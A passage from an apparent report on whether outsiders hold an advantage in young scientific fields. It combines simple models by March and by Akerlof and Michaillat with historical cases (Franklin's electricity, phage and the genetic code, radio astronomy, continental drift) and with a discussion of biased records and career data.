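### An illustration with ten questions

A much smaller example, invented for this report and based loosely on March's model, shows how disagreement among the founders matters. A field has ten yes/no questions to answer. Its ten incumbents all give the same answers, seven of which are right. A newcomer guesses each answer by tossing a coin.

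The newcomer will get five questions right on average, fewer than any incumbent. But of the three questions that all the incumbents have wrong, the newcomer will get about 1.5 right on average, while an eleventh incumbent with the usual answers would get none of them right.

If the ten incumbents had also guessed independently, each would get only five questions right on average, but the chance that all ten are wrong about a given question would be 1 in 1,024. About 99 times in 100, every question would have at least one incumbent who got it right. The newcomer would add about 0.005 correct answers on average, the same as another independently guessing incumbent.

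A preparadigmatic field with rival schools is somewhere in between. Suppose there are three schools, and the members of each share seven right answers. A newcomer can correct little if the schools' mistakes are unrelated, but a lot if the schools have two mistakes in common.

| Incumbents (invented figures) | Questions that nobody has right, on average | Right answers a newcomer adds, on average |
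|---|---|---|
| One shared set of answers, seven right | 3 | 1.5 |
| Three schools with seven right each, mistakes unrelated | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Three schools with seven right each, two mistakes in common | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| Ten independent guessers | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The results in this table depend on how alike the incumbents' errors are, not on the field's age. A field that three friends from one laboratory founded last year could belong in the top row, and a century-old field with feuding schools could belong in the second. Age has an indirect effect, since the members of a closed group come to agree over time in March's model, but how soon depends on how fast they absorb the received view and whom they recruit.

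The same arithmetic applies to the newcomers. If ten physicists enter the field and all give the same answers, the first adds 1.5 right answers on average and the other nine add none. Recruiting ten people from ten different fields would be better, provided their errors differ.

Yes/no questions leave out how good a contribution is. A second model in March's paper helps with this by considering contests to come first, in which a competitor with a lower average can still win if its results vary more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that incumbents' results follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that only a result above 3 is a breakthrough. Outsiders have a lower mean of −0.5 but a standard deviation of 1.5. About 1 outsider in 100 has a breakthrough, against about 1 incumbent in 740, which is a sevenfold advantage for outsiders. If the incumbents' standard deviation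 were also 1.5, about 1 incumbent in 44 would have a breakthrough, and outsiders would do less than half as well. Outsiders who are worse on average therefore have an advantage only if incumbents' work is fairly uniform in quality, which is less likely where there are no common standards.

### Recognising a right answer

A right answer does a field little good if nobody can tell that it's right. March's code learns only from members whose total score is higher than its own, so the model assumes that an organisation can identify them. In the ten-question example, a newcomer would need at least eight right answers to beat the incumbents' seven. A newcomer who guesses has only a 5.5 per cent chance of doing so, but a seven in eight chance of having at least one right answer that the incumbents lack. Researchers who listen only to people with better overall records would miss most of what newcomers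 know.

In this example, newcomers improve their odds by learning the field fairly well, but not so well that they agree with it about everything. Suppose that each round the newcomer has a one in two chance of adopting the incumbents' answer to any question they disagree about. The probability of having at least eight right rises to about 13 per cent after one round and 15 per cent after two. It then falls to 12 per cent after three, and eventually to zero, because the newcomer gives up right answers as well as wrong ones.

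When a field has no accepted tests, people may have to judge by something other than accuracy. Rodan tried replacing March's rule with seniority, so that the code followed the longest-serving members instead of the best-informed ones. Relying partly on seniority did little damage in a stable environment, where longer-serving members tended to know more. When seniority was the only criterion, the organisation stopped learning. Recruits still had correct beliefs that the code lacked, but those beliefs no longer affected it.

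### False paradigms and weak tests

In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018), the economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat modelled what happens when scientists choose their successors and favour people who agree with them. The model has two paradigms, one of which describes the world better, though nobody knows which. Established scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and keep it for life. A randomly chosen established scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure. Those who get it go on to train and judge others, and the rest leave.

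The judges see the quality of a candidate's work, which is only a noisy sign of whether the paradigm behind it is right. Let α be the probability that an unbiased judge rejects a candidate from the better paradigm, and β the probability that an unbiased judge accepts one from the worse paradigm. The field's *power* is 1 − β, the probability that an unbiased judge rejects a candidate from the worse paradigm. Bias, ε, shifts these probabilities in favour of the judge's own paradigm. For example, a judge from the better paradigm rejects its candidates with probability (1 − ε)α, while a judge from the worse paradigm rejects those same candidates with probability (1 + ε)α.

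With no bias, the better paradigm always wins eventually, however weak the tests. With bias and enough power, it still always wins. But with bias and low power, it wins only if its share of the established scientists starts above

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

Suppose that unbiased judges would accept 60 per cent of candidates from the better paradigm and 50 per cent from the worse, and that ε is 0.2. The threshold is then about 22 per cent. If only a tenth of established scientists hold the better paradigm, most of its candidates face a hostile judge. Overall, 53.6 per cent of its candidates get tenure, against 58 per cent of their rivals. The better paradigm shrinks, although its candidates do better work and its opponents are no more biased than its supporters.

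Better tests can save the better paradigm. In this example, raising power from 50 to 54 per cent is enough for it to start growing from a share of one tenth. An outsider who brings a more powerful test may therefore help such a field more than one who brings a better theory, because a better theory could still lose.

One of Akerlof and Michaillat's four historical illustrations involves an outsider. In 1887 Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer, argued in an economics journal that an economy could have the capacity to produce more than its customers were willing and able to pay for. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and Crocker later complained that no professional economist had publicly accepted it. Economists took such theories seriously only after the Great Depression and Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. Michaillat adds in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*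 that Google Scholar listed only three citations of Crocker's article, one of them from his own work with Akerlof.

Sometimes a good test exists but the judges don't use it. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled early with those bled later, and found that the death rate was 76 per cent higher in the group bled early. Yet a leading medical textbook still recommended local bloodletting for robust patients in an edition of 1942. Physicians advanced by showing that they could carry out existing treatments. These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they illustrate it but don't test it.

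### Early entrenchment

As power falls towards α, the tests become less able to distinguish the two paradigms, and the threshold rises towards one half. At that limit, whichever side starts with the majority wins. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat 2017), an earlier version of the paper, notes that this happens even if neither side has an advantage in evidence or bias. That version also lets bias differ between the sides. Its formula implies that when the tests are useless and one side is twice as biased as the other, the more biased side wins if it holds more than a third of the posts.

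A young field may well have tests this weak, since its members haven't agreed on what counts as a good result. It also has few established people, so a majority may be a few friends who entered the field first. The model doesn't require a tenure system. Akerlof and Michaillat say it could equally describe hiring, grants or journal publication, all of which a field can have before it has a paradigm.

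In the model, the winner is settled early, but the losing side disappears slowly. If the tests are useless, ε is 0.2 and each established scientist trains one student every two years, the majority takes about 38 years to grow from 60 to 90 per cent. The model leaves out chance, which would matter a great deal in a field of ten people, where one or two retirements could reverse the majority.

The model has no outsiders, but adding some shows why it could matter when they arrive. Suppose the tests are useless and a field has ten established researchers, six who favor one paradigm and four who favor the other. If three outsiders join the smaller group as established researchers, they give it a majority of seven to six, and it goes on to win. In a field of 1,000 with the same split, it would take more than 200 outsiders to reverse the majority. Each early outsider therefore has far more influence,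 but can just as easily entrench the worse paradigm.

Entrenchment makes incumbents' errors more alike, which gives outsiders more to correct. But the incumbents who share those errors also judge the corrections, and when tests are weak, they can reject them without being obviously unreasonable. So an outsider could have a large advantage in finding right answers but no advantage in getting them accepted.

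One remedy is to bring in outsiders as judges. In the model from *Interdisciplinarity Can Aid the Spread of Better Methods Between Scientific Communities*, reviewers' preference for their own methods can protect poor ones, and reviewers who lack the competence to assess a better method may fail to adopt it. Smaldino (2022), in *The spread of scientific methods within and between communities*, describes how contact with other fields can overcome these obstacles by letting researchers get meaningful credit from people outside their own community and consider methods that others use. The outsiders in this model help good work spread, even if they don't produce any of it in the field themselves.

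### What these models cannot show

None of these models contains data on how often outsiders make discoveries. March gave his recruits independent beliefs, so his model couldn't have found that newcomers lack variety. Akerlof and Michaillat assume that somebody has already invented a better paradigm, so their model covers which ideas a field accepts, not who is likely to think of them. Nobody has measured p₁ or ε for a particular young field, and different values can reverse the results.

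March's recruits are also closer to beginners than to outsiders, because their beliefs are random rather than drawn from another field. March's code can take one correct belief from a recruit and ignore the other 29, but scientific beliefs often depend on one another. For example, chemists could hardly have adopted Dalton's fixed proportions without his view of what counted as a chemical reaction. March's model also has a single code, whereas a preparadigmatic field has one for each school, and the model doesn't cover how they compete.

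It is also hard to tell at the time how similar incumbents' errors are, because people who knew which errors they shared would correct them. A recruiter can count how many incumbents trained in the same place or use the same methods, but incumbents can also be alike because they have all learned the same truths, which leaves a newcomer nothing to correct.

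## Historical cases: electricity, molecular biology, radio astronomy and continental drift

Historians can see in hindsight which mistakes a field's members shared, who corrected them and where those people came from. Kuhn used eighteenth-century electricity as an example of a field with competing schools. Molecular biology and radio astronomy were new in the middle of the twentieth century, though each developed alongside a mature science. Geology was already mature when Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, argued that the continents move. Outsiders were prominent in all four cases, but they had different things to offer and met very different receptions.

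### Franklin and the electricians

By the 1740s, the people who called themselves "electricians" disagreed about which electrical effects were basic. Kuhn sorts them into three groups. The first treated attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing as basic, explained repulsion as mechanical rebound, and postponed the study of conduction. A second, very small group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. The third thought of electricity as a fluid and started from conduction.

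The most successful theorist was the Abbé Nollet in Paris. In 1745 he published a system in which jets of electrical fluid stream out of an electrified body while others stream in. According to Gauvin, in *Sparks and Lightning*, this system had wider support until 1752 than any earlier theory of electricity. But Nollet couldn't explain the Leyden jar, although he used it to shock 180 soldiers at once to entertain the French king.

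Benjamin Franklin, a Philadelphia printer who had left school at ten, came to electricity at 37, when he saw a travelling lecturer's experiments in Boston in 1743. Two or three years later Peter Collinson, a fellow of the Royal Society in London, sent Philadelphia's library a glass tube with instructions for using it. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Franklin, Benjamin* (2008) stresses that he was self-taught but well educated. He had read Newton's *Opticks*, Boyle and several leading contemporary experimenters. He could also build his own instruments, and he worked with three friends, who made some of the group's discoveries.

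Franklin's main idea was that every body normally holds a certain quantity of a single electrical fluid. Rubbing creates none of it, but moves some from one body to another, leaving one with too much ("plus") and the other with too little ("minus"). *Experiments and Observations on Electricity, Made at Philadelphia in America* illustrates this with an experiment involving three people. A stands on wax, which insulates him, and rubs a glass tube. B, also on wax, draws the electricity off the tube with his knuckle. C stands on the floor. C gets a spark from either of the others, but A and B get a stronger spark from each other, and afterwards neither has any charge. Franklin's theory explains these results because B has gained the fluid that A lost.

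He treated the Leyden jar in the same way. Suppose the top and bottom of the jar each start with 20 units of electricity, and each stroke of the tube pushes one unit in at the top. One unit then leaves at the bottom. After n strokes the two parts hold

20 + n and 20 − n

so the total stays at 40, and after 20 strokes the bottom is empty and the jar will take no more. It also follows that nobody can charge a jar whose outside has no way of losing electricity. Franklin predicted, correctly, that the jar would charge just as well through its outer coating if the experimenter grounded the wire on the inside. He then looked for the place where the jar kept its power. He poured the water out of a charged jar into an empty one, which showed no sign of charge. When he refilled the original jar with fresh water, it gave a shock as before, so the power was in the glass.

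Franklin's distance from Paris and London seems to have slowed him down more than it helped him. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, thought that the Americans mistook effects Europeans already knew for new ones. Franklin worried that his letters might "contain nothing new". In a letter that the National Humanities Center reprints, he complains that he sent an essay on lightning to London more than a year earlier and has heard nothing since.

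William Watson, who came up with positive and negative charge at about the same time as Franklin, is the best evidence that the idea did not require distance from the centre of the field. Watson was in London and belonged to the Royal Society, and Physics Today's *William Watson* (2015) notes that he reached the idea independently. Franklin wrote that part of the same reasoning had occurred to the Philadelphians some months before Watson's pamphlet reached them.

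The fluid school explains more of Franklin's success. Its members had produced the Leyden jar, and Kuhn says Franklin wanted to explain the jar almost from the start of his research. He therefore took both his picture of electricity and its most revealing problem from the school, and did better with them than its other members had. The jar was so new that no European had spent long studying it. An intelligent newcomer could catch up within a year or two, as we'd expect in a field with little to learn. Franklin then overtook everyone, probably more because of his own abilities than because he was an outsider. Heilbron (1976), in *Franklin's physics*, singles out his ability to get to the heart of a matter and express it plainly.

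It's hard to find insiders to compare Franklin with. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, he was the first scientist to become famous for work wholly in electricity. William Watson, who also studied electricity, was known for his botany as well. When everyone in a field came from another field, calling one of them an outsider may only mean that he arrived a little later.

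Electrical researchers judged Franklin's work quickly once it was in print. Collinson had the letters published as a book in 1751, and a French translation followed a year later. In May 1752 French experimenters put up a tall iron rod, as Franklin had suggested, and drew sparks from it during a storm. The Royal Society gave him its Copley Medal in 1753. *Franklin's Electrical Atmospheres* says that his theory was accepted rapidly and widely. Anyone with a Leyden jar and a glass tube could repeat most of the experiments, and this must have helped Franklin, then an unknown printer, more than any lack of gatekeepers did.

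Franklin's theory still couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Franz Aepinus, one of his followers, fixed this in 1759 by assuming that particles of ordinary matter also repel one another when they have lost their electrical fluid. According to *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), historians now see Franklin's ideas as one stage in a long evolution, and no longer as a revolution. If they're right, Franklin was a newcomer who greatly improved an existing line of work, which is a smaller achievement than Kuhn attributes to newcomers.

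Other newcomers did worse. In the late 1740s the Venetian lawyer Gianfrancesco Pivati claimed that the healing power of medicines could pass through the wall of an electrified glass tube into a patient. Franklin read about electrical purges and odours of this sort in the Royal Society's journal. Nollet went to Italy to see the effects for himself and couldn't find them. He was right that this outsider's discovery was false, even though he was an incumbent whose own theory was about to be displaced.

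### Physicists, phage and the genetic code

Max Delbrück trained as a theoretical physicist in Germany and turned to biology in the 1930s. Niels Bohr had suggested in a lecture that explaining living things might require principles that physicists didn't yet have, and Delbrück hoped to find them. He wanted an organism simple enough to study as physicists study atoms. At the California Institute of Technology, he found the biochemist Emory Ellis growing and counting bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Ellis taught him the techniques, and in 1939 they published a way of following one round of infection from start to finish.

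The incumbents in molecular biology were geneticists and biochemists. The geneticists had a successful theory of inheritance but didn't know what a gene consisted of. The biochemists knew how to purify and analyse large molecules, but most weren't studying genes. So the field was closer to biochemistry in Kuhn's account, where people from mature specialties combine what they already know, than to a field without paradigms.

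The best-known early result of the phage group, the circle that formed around Delbrück, came in 1943. When phages attack a culture of bacteria, a few bacteria survive and have resistant descendants. Either contact with the virus makes a few cells resistant, or some cells had already become resistant by chance mutation. Salvador Luria, who had trained in medicine, realised that growing many small cultures separately would distinguish the two. If every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant on contact, the number of survivors per culture should follow a Poisson distribution, for which

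variance = mean

If mutations happen while the culture is growing, an early mutant will leave many resistant descendants. A few cultures will then contain huge numbers of survivors and most will contain hardly any, so the variance will be much larger than the mean. Luria grew the cultures and Delbrück worked out the mathematics. They found that the variance was much larger than the mean.

Delbrück's training was useful here, but he needed a colleague who knew bacteria and had thought of the experiment. He was less successful with the problem that had brought him to biology, because the new principles were never found. The phage group was also slow to take up biochemistry. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that DNA could transfer a hereditary trait between bacteria, but phage researchers made little use of this until Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published their own evidence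 of DNA's genetic role in 1952.

From 1945, Delbrück's summer course at Cold Spring Harbor taught phage methods to newcomers, many of them physicists. Others came to the field through *What Is Life?* (1944), in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger popularised Delbrück's early ideas about the gene. Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins both moved from wartime physics into biology. But physicists did not work out the structure of DNA alone. In *Approximation of genetic code via cell-free protein synthesis directed by template RNA*, Nirenberg, Matthaei and colleagues credit knowledge of its chemical structure mainly to Erwin Chargaff, Wilkins, James Watson and Crick, with their colleagues. Chargaff was a biochemist, and Watson had trained in zoology.

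Physicists did less well on the next problem, how DNA specifies proteins. DNA has four kinds of base, and proteins are chains of twenty kinds of amino acid. Pairs of bases could specify only 4² = 16 amino acids, while triplets allow 4³ = 64. In 1954 George Gamow, a physicist best known for his work on the Big Bang, proposed a code of overlapping triplets, in which bases 1, 2 and 3 would specify one amino acid, bases 2, 3 and 4 the next, and so on. The geometry of his scheme sorted the triplets into exactly twenty kinds.

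The number was encouraging, but the overlap was a mistake. Two neighbouring amino acids would depend on only four bases between them, and there are

4⁴ = 256

sequences of four bases. Twenty amino acids can form 20² = 400 ordered pairs, so under any code like this at least 144 of the pairs could never occur in a protein. Crick criticised Gamow's scheme early in 1955, as Bioinformatics Home's *Deciphering the genetic code* notes. By 1957 biochemists had worked out enough protein sequences for Sydney Brenner to rule out every overlapping triplet code.

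Crick made his criticism in a note to the RNA Tie Club, which Gamow and Watson had founded in 1954. It had twenty members, one for each amino acid. Futility Closet's *RNA Tie Club* (2017) lists the physicists Richard Feynman and Edward Teller among them, but also at least five biochemists, so the club had people with the relevant background.

In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel suggested a more elegant code. Without overlaps, a cell has to know where each triplet begins. They proposed that only some triplets have a meaning, and that a reader who starts in the wrong place will never come across one that does. This excludes AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU, because a run of any one letter reads the same from every starting point. The other 60 triplets form sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, which turn into one another when the reader shifts along a repeating sequence. Only one member of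 each set can have a meaning, so the most amino acids that the code can specify is

(64 − 4) ÷ 3 = 20

This is exactly the right number, and the code was still wrong.

Marshall Nirenberg, a biochemist at the National Institutes of Health, was not a member of the club. He and Heinrich Matthaei, a visiting postdoctoral researcher, had a bacterial extract that could make protein without living cells. They had found that it did so when they added RNA but not DNA, according to Scientific American's *The Forgotten Code Cracker*. Nirenberg then obtained poly-U, an artificial RNA whose only base is uracil (U). Sharrer describes the test in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*. On 27 May 1961, Matthaei added poly-U to 20 tubes, each containing a different radioactive amino acid. Only the tube with labelled phenylalanine yielded radioactive protein. If the code used three-letter words, UUU therefore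 stood for phenylalanine, although the theorists' elegant code had given UUU no meaning.

Nirenberg is sometimes cited as a successful outsider, and he was certainly outside the leading circle. The Office of NIH History points out that none of its members found the answer before he did. His independence may have helped him, because a theorist who believed the 1957 code would have had little reason to try poly-U. But he solved the problem with the methods of his own discipline, biochemistry. He was an outsider if the field is the theory of the code, but an incumbent if it is the study of how cells make proteins. Severo Ochoa, another biochemist, who already had a Nobel Prize, was soon competing with him to find further code words. Ochoa had the same training and a much bigger reputation, which suggests that biochemistry mattered more than being unknown.

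Molecular biologists also recognised the result quickly. *Marshall Warren Nirenberg* recounts that Nirenberg presented it to a small audience in Moscow in August 1961, and that Crick persuaded the organisers to let him give the talk again the next day. Crick, the most prominent theorist in the field, was helping to publicise an experiment that contradicted his own code. It was easy to see that one tube was radioactive and the others weren't, so nobody had to rely on Nirenberg's reputation.

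The code Gamow proposed when he entered biology was wrong, but Nirenberg and his colleagues wrote that it had stimulated a great deal of interest in the problem. In *The Current Status of the RNA Code*, Nirenberg and Jones also credit him and Crick with correctly suggesting that several code words may stand for one amino acid. Whether Gamow counts as a successful outsider depends on how much of this a historian considers a contribution.

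### Radio engineers and the astronomers

Karl Jansky studied interference on the transatlantic radio-telephone link for Bell Telephone Laboratories. Part of the noise came back every 23 hours and 56 minutes, the time the earth takes to turn once relative to the stars. A day relative to the sun is four minutes longer, so the noise had to come from beyond the solar system. In the early 1930s he traced it to the Milky Way.

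Grote Reber, another radio engineer, followed this up on his own. In 1937, at his own expense, he built a dish in his yard from scrap lumber, sheet metal and parts of a Ford. By 1942 he had mapped bright radio sources in Cygnus and Cassiopeia that didn't match anything obvious in an ordinary telescope. The American Institute of Physics describes him as the world's only radio astronomer for nearly a decade.

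The incumbents were optical astronomers, and they mostly left the subject alone. But Fred Whipple and Jesse Greenstein at Harvard tried to explain Jansky's noise in 1937, and the *Astrophysical Journal* published Reber's results, so University of Sheffield's *Radio astronomy* overstates the neglect when it says that astronomers completely ignored Jansky's finding. The noise didn't contradict any theory they held, and few of them knew how to build a receiver. A lack of interest and equipment therefore seems a better explanation than commitment to an old paradigm.

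The Second World War provided radio astronomy with people and equipment. Martin Ryle, Bernard Lovell and Antony Hewish all worked on radar in Britain and, according to the University of Cambridge, went on to lead the country's radio astronomy. Stanley Hey, another wartime radar researcher, reported radio waves from the sun in 1946, though German radar antennas in Denmark had already picked them up in 1939 and 1940. ICOMOS–IAU's *Thematic Study on Astronomical Heritage* describes how radar experts quickly adapted their equipment to study the sky after the war.

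Early radio astronomers didn't need any special insight into astronomy to make their first discoveries. Lovell built larger and larger aerials to detect radar echoes from cosmic rays, the fast particles that arrive from space. He never found the echoes, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *How radio astronomy changed our view of the Universe*, but the aerials turned out to be ideal for radio astronomy. Harwit (1981), in *Physicists and astronomy*, argues that discoveries in astronomy follow new technology, which gives physicists an increasingly large role. The physicist Oliver Lodge had tried to detect radio waves from the sun in the 1890s, but failed because his receiver wasn't sensitive enough and Liverpool was full of electrical interference.

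The newcomers' ignorance of astronomy mattered more when they had to explain what they had found. At first Ryle thought most radio sources were a new kind of star within our own galaxy. In 1951 his colleague Graham Smith measured the position of the source in Cygnus accurately enough for two optical astronomers, Walter Baade and Rudolph Minkowski, to find it with the large telescope on Palomar Mountain and identify it as a distant galaxy.

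*Astronomy Transformed* (1976), by the sociologists David Edge and Michael Mulkay, is a history of the British radio astronomy groups. It describes physicists who brought their own techniques and remained in physics departments for years. Edge and Mulkay found little of the resistance that a reader of Kuhn might expect. The radio astronomers explored things that optical astronomers had no means of studying. They weren't responding to a crisis in optical astronomy or trying to replace its theories, and the two groups came to cooperate as each needed the other's results. Edge had taken his doctorate in radio astronomy at Cambridge before turning to sociology, which gave him excellent access but perhaps also a kinder view of how the radio astronomers got on with everyone else.

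Outsiders clearly founded radio astronomy, much as physicists with rockets later founded X-ray astronomy, but the case is almost useless for measuring an outsider advantage. Outsiders did all the work in Reber's day, so there were no incumbents to compare them with. Comparing radio astronomers with optical astronomers instead would mostly measure the value of having a radio telescope.

### Wegener and the geologists

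Wegener first presented his theory of continental drift in 1912. Many geologists explained the matching fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener knew enough geophysics to see that a land bridge could not sink, because the rock of the continents is lighter than the rock beneath it and effectively floats on it. He proposed instead that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had then moved apart.

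Wegener couldn't convincingly explain what moved the continents. He also thought that Greenland was moving many metres a year, while continents move only centimetres. Trefil mentions another false idea, that the average height of the continents increases with time.

Many geologists were scathing about Wegener's theory of continental drift. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes most of the attacks as aimed at Wegener himself, an outsider who seemed to be undermining the foundations of geology. But it also mentions Frank Taylor, an American geologist who had published a similar theory in 1910 and was ignored by most of his colleagues. If geologists had rejected drift because Wegener was an outsider, Taylor should have had a better hearing, but he had a worse one. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially since Wegener's work was more thorough, but they count against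 attributing his reception to his discipline.

*Plate tectonics* also finds little credibility in explanations based on Wegener's training or nationality. Scientists widely recognised his contributions to geophysics, and *Nature* gave him a full-page obituary. The European Geosciences Union adds that he had a reputation as a geologist in his own lifetime, so even the label "outsider" is doubtful. His idea also had supporters who were clearly insiders. Alexander du Toit, a leading South African geologist, collected evidence for it, and around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow convection in the earth's mantle could move the continents. This was much the sort of mechanism Wegener lacked, but most geologists still weren't persuaded.

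Geologists changed their minds about continental drift when better data arrived. After the Second World War, research ships towed magnetometers, instruments that navies had used to find submarines, across the oceans. The readings showed stripes of alternating magnetic direction in the seabed rock. In 1963, Frederick Vine, a 24-year-old research student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews suggested that molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, sets with the direction of the earth's magnetic field at the time, and then moves away on both sides. Because the field reverses now and then, the stripes record the spreading of the seabed. By Trefil's account, once data of this kind came in, geologists adopted the new paradigm in less than five years.

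Vine fits the "very young" half of Kuhn's claim, but he had trained in the earth sciences. So in the mature field of the four, an outsider (if Wegener was one) had the central idea about fifty years before insiders with new instruments made it convincing. Trefil also notes that the theory geologists accepted, plate tectonics, wasn't Wegener's, though it kept the moving continents. It's therefore unfair to say that geologists spent fifty years rejecting a theory they later adopted, and they were right to reject some of what Wegener proposed.

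Geologists also had good reason to be wary of outsiders from other sciences. In the late nineteenth century Lord Kelvin, one of the most famous physicists alive, calculated how long the earth would have taken to cool from a molten state. By 1897 he had settled on 20 to 40 million years, and many geologists tried to fit their history of the earth into that time. The earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Holmes, who also came to geology with a physicist's methods, later helped correct the error by dating rocks from their radioactivity, and *Plate tectonics* suggests that being an outsider probably helped him when he began.

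### The four cases compared

| Case | Incumbents | What the entrants brought | What they lacked | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Rival schools, with few or no people trained in the subject | Wide reading, skill with instruments and a clear account of charge | Up-to-date news from Europe | Slow at first, then rapid acceptance |
| Molecular biology | Geneticists and biochemists | Mathematics, simple organisms and a taste for theory | Biochemistry | Quick, when an experiment gave a plain answer |
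| Radio astronomy | None in the radio field, with optical astronomers next door | Receivers and aerials | Knowledge of astronomy | Little interest, then cooperation |
| Continental drift | Geologists with an accepted picture of a fixed earth | Geophysics and a wide range of evidence | A mechanism and decisive data | Hostility from many, support from some |

Incumbents' commitment to an existing paradigm was a significant obstacle only for Wegener, as we would expect from Kuhn's reasoning. In the three young fields, entrants seldom had to persuade people to give up a whole way of working. Nollet did have a system to defend, but he couldn't stop other electricians from trying Franklin's experiments.

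Outsiders in the young fields did best when they brought a method or an instrument. Delbrück's mathematics worked when applied to Luria's bacterial cultures, and the radar physicists' aerials detected things nobody else could. Those who brought mainly a theory did worse, even when they were brilliant. Gamow's proposed genetic code was wrong, Delbrück never found the new principles he was looking for, and most of the radio sources Ryle took for stars were galaxies. Franklin is only a partial exception, because he tested his theory at every step with apparatus he had made himself. This fits the idea that outsiders' advantage comes from skills that incumbents can't easily learn from a book.

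Most of the successful entrants also had help from someone who knew the field. Ellis and Luria helped Delbrück, Collinson helped Franklin, and the Palomar astronomers helped Ryle's group. Reber had hardly any such help, and his maps had little effect until the radar physicists arrived. Outsiders and incumbents worked together often enough that giving either all the credit would be misleading.

But these patterns come from four cases that writers on science already liked to discuss. Someone with a different view could choose four others.

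### What successes leave out

People who cite Wegener usually argue that because scientists scorned a lone maverick who turned out to be right, lone mavericks are often right. A column in the North Coast Journal complains that people use this argument to defend all kinds of strange claims, and points out that many scientists took Wegener's ideas seriously. The argument would be bad even if every geologist had laughed at him, because to know how often mavericks are right, we'd also have to count the ones who were wrong, and hardly anyone writes about them.

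Failed outsiders are especially easy to lose. An incumbent who achieves nothing may still hold a post in the field for thirty years and appear in its directories. A physicist who spends two years on biology and gets nowhere goes back to physics, and may leave no trace in biology. In a made-up example, a field's records list 20 outsiders and 80 incumbents, and each group made five breakthroughs. Outsiders are then a share p = 0.2 of the field and made a share b = 0.5 of its breakthroughs, so the ratio of their rate to the incumbents' is

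R = (0.5 / 0.5) ÷ (0.2 / 0.8) = 4

If another 60 outsiders tried, failed and left no record, there were really 80 of each, R is 1, and the apparent advantage came entirely from the missing records.

The successes that people remember can also be a biased selection. A printer who tames lightning makes a better story than a professor who improves on his own earlier work. Suppose that writers retell an outsider's breakthrough with probability m₁ and an incumbent's with probability m₂. Anyone who relies on their stories will then tend to find a ratio of

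R × (m₁ / m₂)

even with a perfect count of everyone who tried. If writers retell six out of ten breakthroughs by outsiders and two out of ten by incumbents, outsiders with no advantage at all will appear to have a threefold one.

This bias can also run the other way, because people tend to credit whoever is already famous. Scientific American's *Marshall Nirenberg forgotten father of the genetic code dies* reports that Nirenberg was dismayed in 2006 to come across a new biography titled *Francis Crick: Discoverer of the Genetic Code*. If obscure outsiders often lose credit this way, m₁ could be smaller than m₂, and the familiar stories would understate what outsiders have done.

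Even a correctly remembered success may be the work of more people than the one it is named after. Kuhn admitted that naming a long episode after one person, such as Franklin, is an "unfortunate simplification", and that the choice of name is somewhat arbitrary. If historians had named the theory of positive and negative charge after William Watson, a fellow of the Royal Society, the same events would count as an insider's success. With only a handful of cases, a few choices like this can decide whether outsiders seem to have an advantage.

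More stories of the same kind won't solve these problems. Historians would do better to start with a list of people drawn up before anyone knew how they would do, such as everyone who took Delbrück's phage course in its early years and the biologists who began work on the same problems at the same time. They could then follow everyone on the list, including those who went back to physics.

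## Career and publication data on new fields

Directories, prize records and publication databases cover many scientists whom no historian would write about, including people who achieved little, so they are a useful check on the famous cases. But their compilers weren't trying to identify outsiders, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as a scientist's age, the years since a first paper, or the number of subjects a person has published in. These don't always identify people who came from another field.

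### X-ray astronomy

The atmosphere blocks X-rays from space, so astronomers could not study them until physicists had rockets to carry detectors above it. Riccardo Giacconi, whose group found the first X-ray source beyond the solar system in 1962, was a cosmic-ray physicist working for a private company.

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn and the historian Richard Hirsh used this new specialty to ask whether marginal scientists are especially innovative. They might be because of what Robert Merton called focused naïveté, which Gieryn and Hirsh described as "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories". It lets people work on problems that specialists consider impossible or dull.

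The year after Gieryn and Hirsh's *Marginality and innovation in science* appeared, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published a two-page comment on it. He lists the comment in *Abstracts 1-199* as "Is the marginality effect all that marginal?", questioning in the title whether the effect is slight. The political scientist Roger Handberg also responded, in *Response To Gieryn And Hirsh* (1984), and Gieryn and Hirsh replied to both. Because the size of the effect is disputed even within one specialty, it isn't strong evidence either way on whether outsiders have a greater advantage in young fields.

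Researchers can also disagree about who is "marginal", since the word can mean young, trained in another discipline, employed somewhere obscure, or poorly connected. Giacconi was marginal to astronomy, but hardly anyone was better placed to build an X-ray detector. Two studies of the same discovery could reach opposite conclusions if one classified him as marginal and the other as central.

Records of who entered radio or X-ray astronomy are easier to interpret. Most of those who took up either field during its early growth had recently finished their doctorates, and the older astronomers were, the less likely they were to start. The records cover Americans who had published at least once since 1950 and who either gave astronomy or a closely related field as their main discipline in a 1974 directory or belonged to the American Astronomical Society in 1975. Phage research looks similar. Nicholas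 Mullins counted 41 scientists who took it up between 1945 and 1966, and 41.5 per cent of them did so before finishing a doctorate or within three years afterwards.

The finding about astronomers is a rate of joining the new field, since the records also include people who stayed with optical telescopes. Mullins's figure is only the share of joiners who were junior, so it doesn't show that junior people were more likely to join.

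Neither finding measures the quality of the work, and a simple explanation could account for both. People who have just finished a doctorate have to choose a topic anyway, whereas an established astronomer has to put other work aside and, at least in mature fields, usually faces a penalty for the change.

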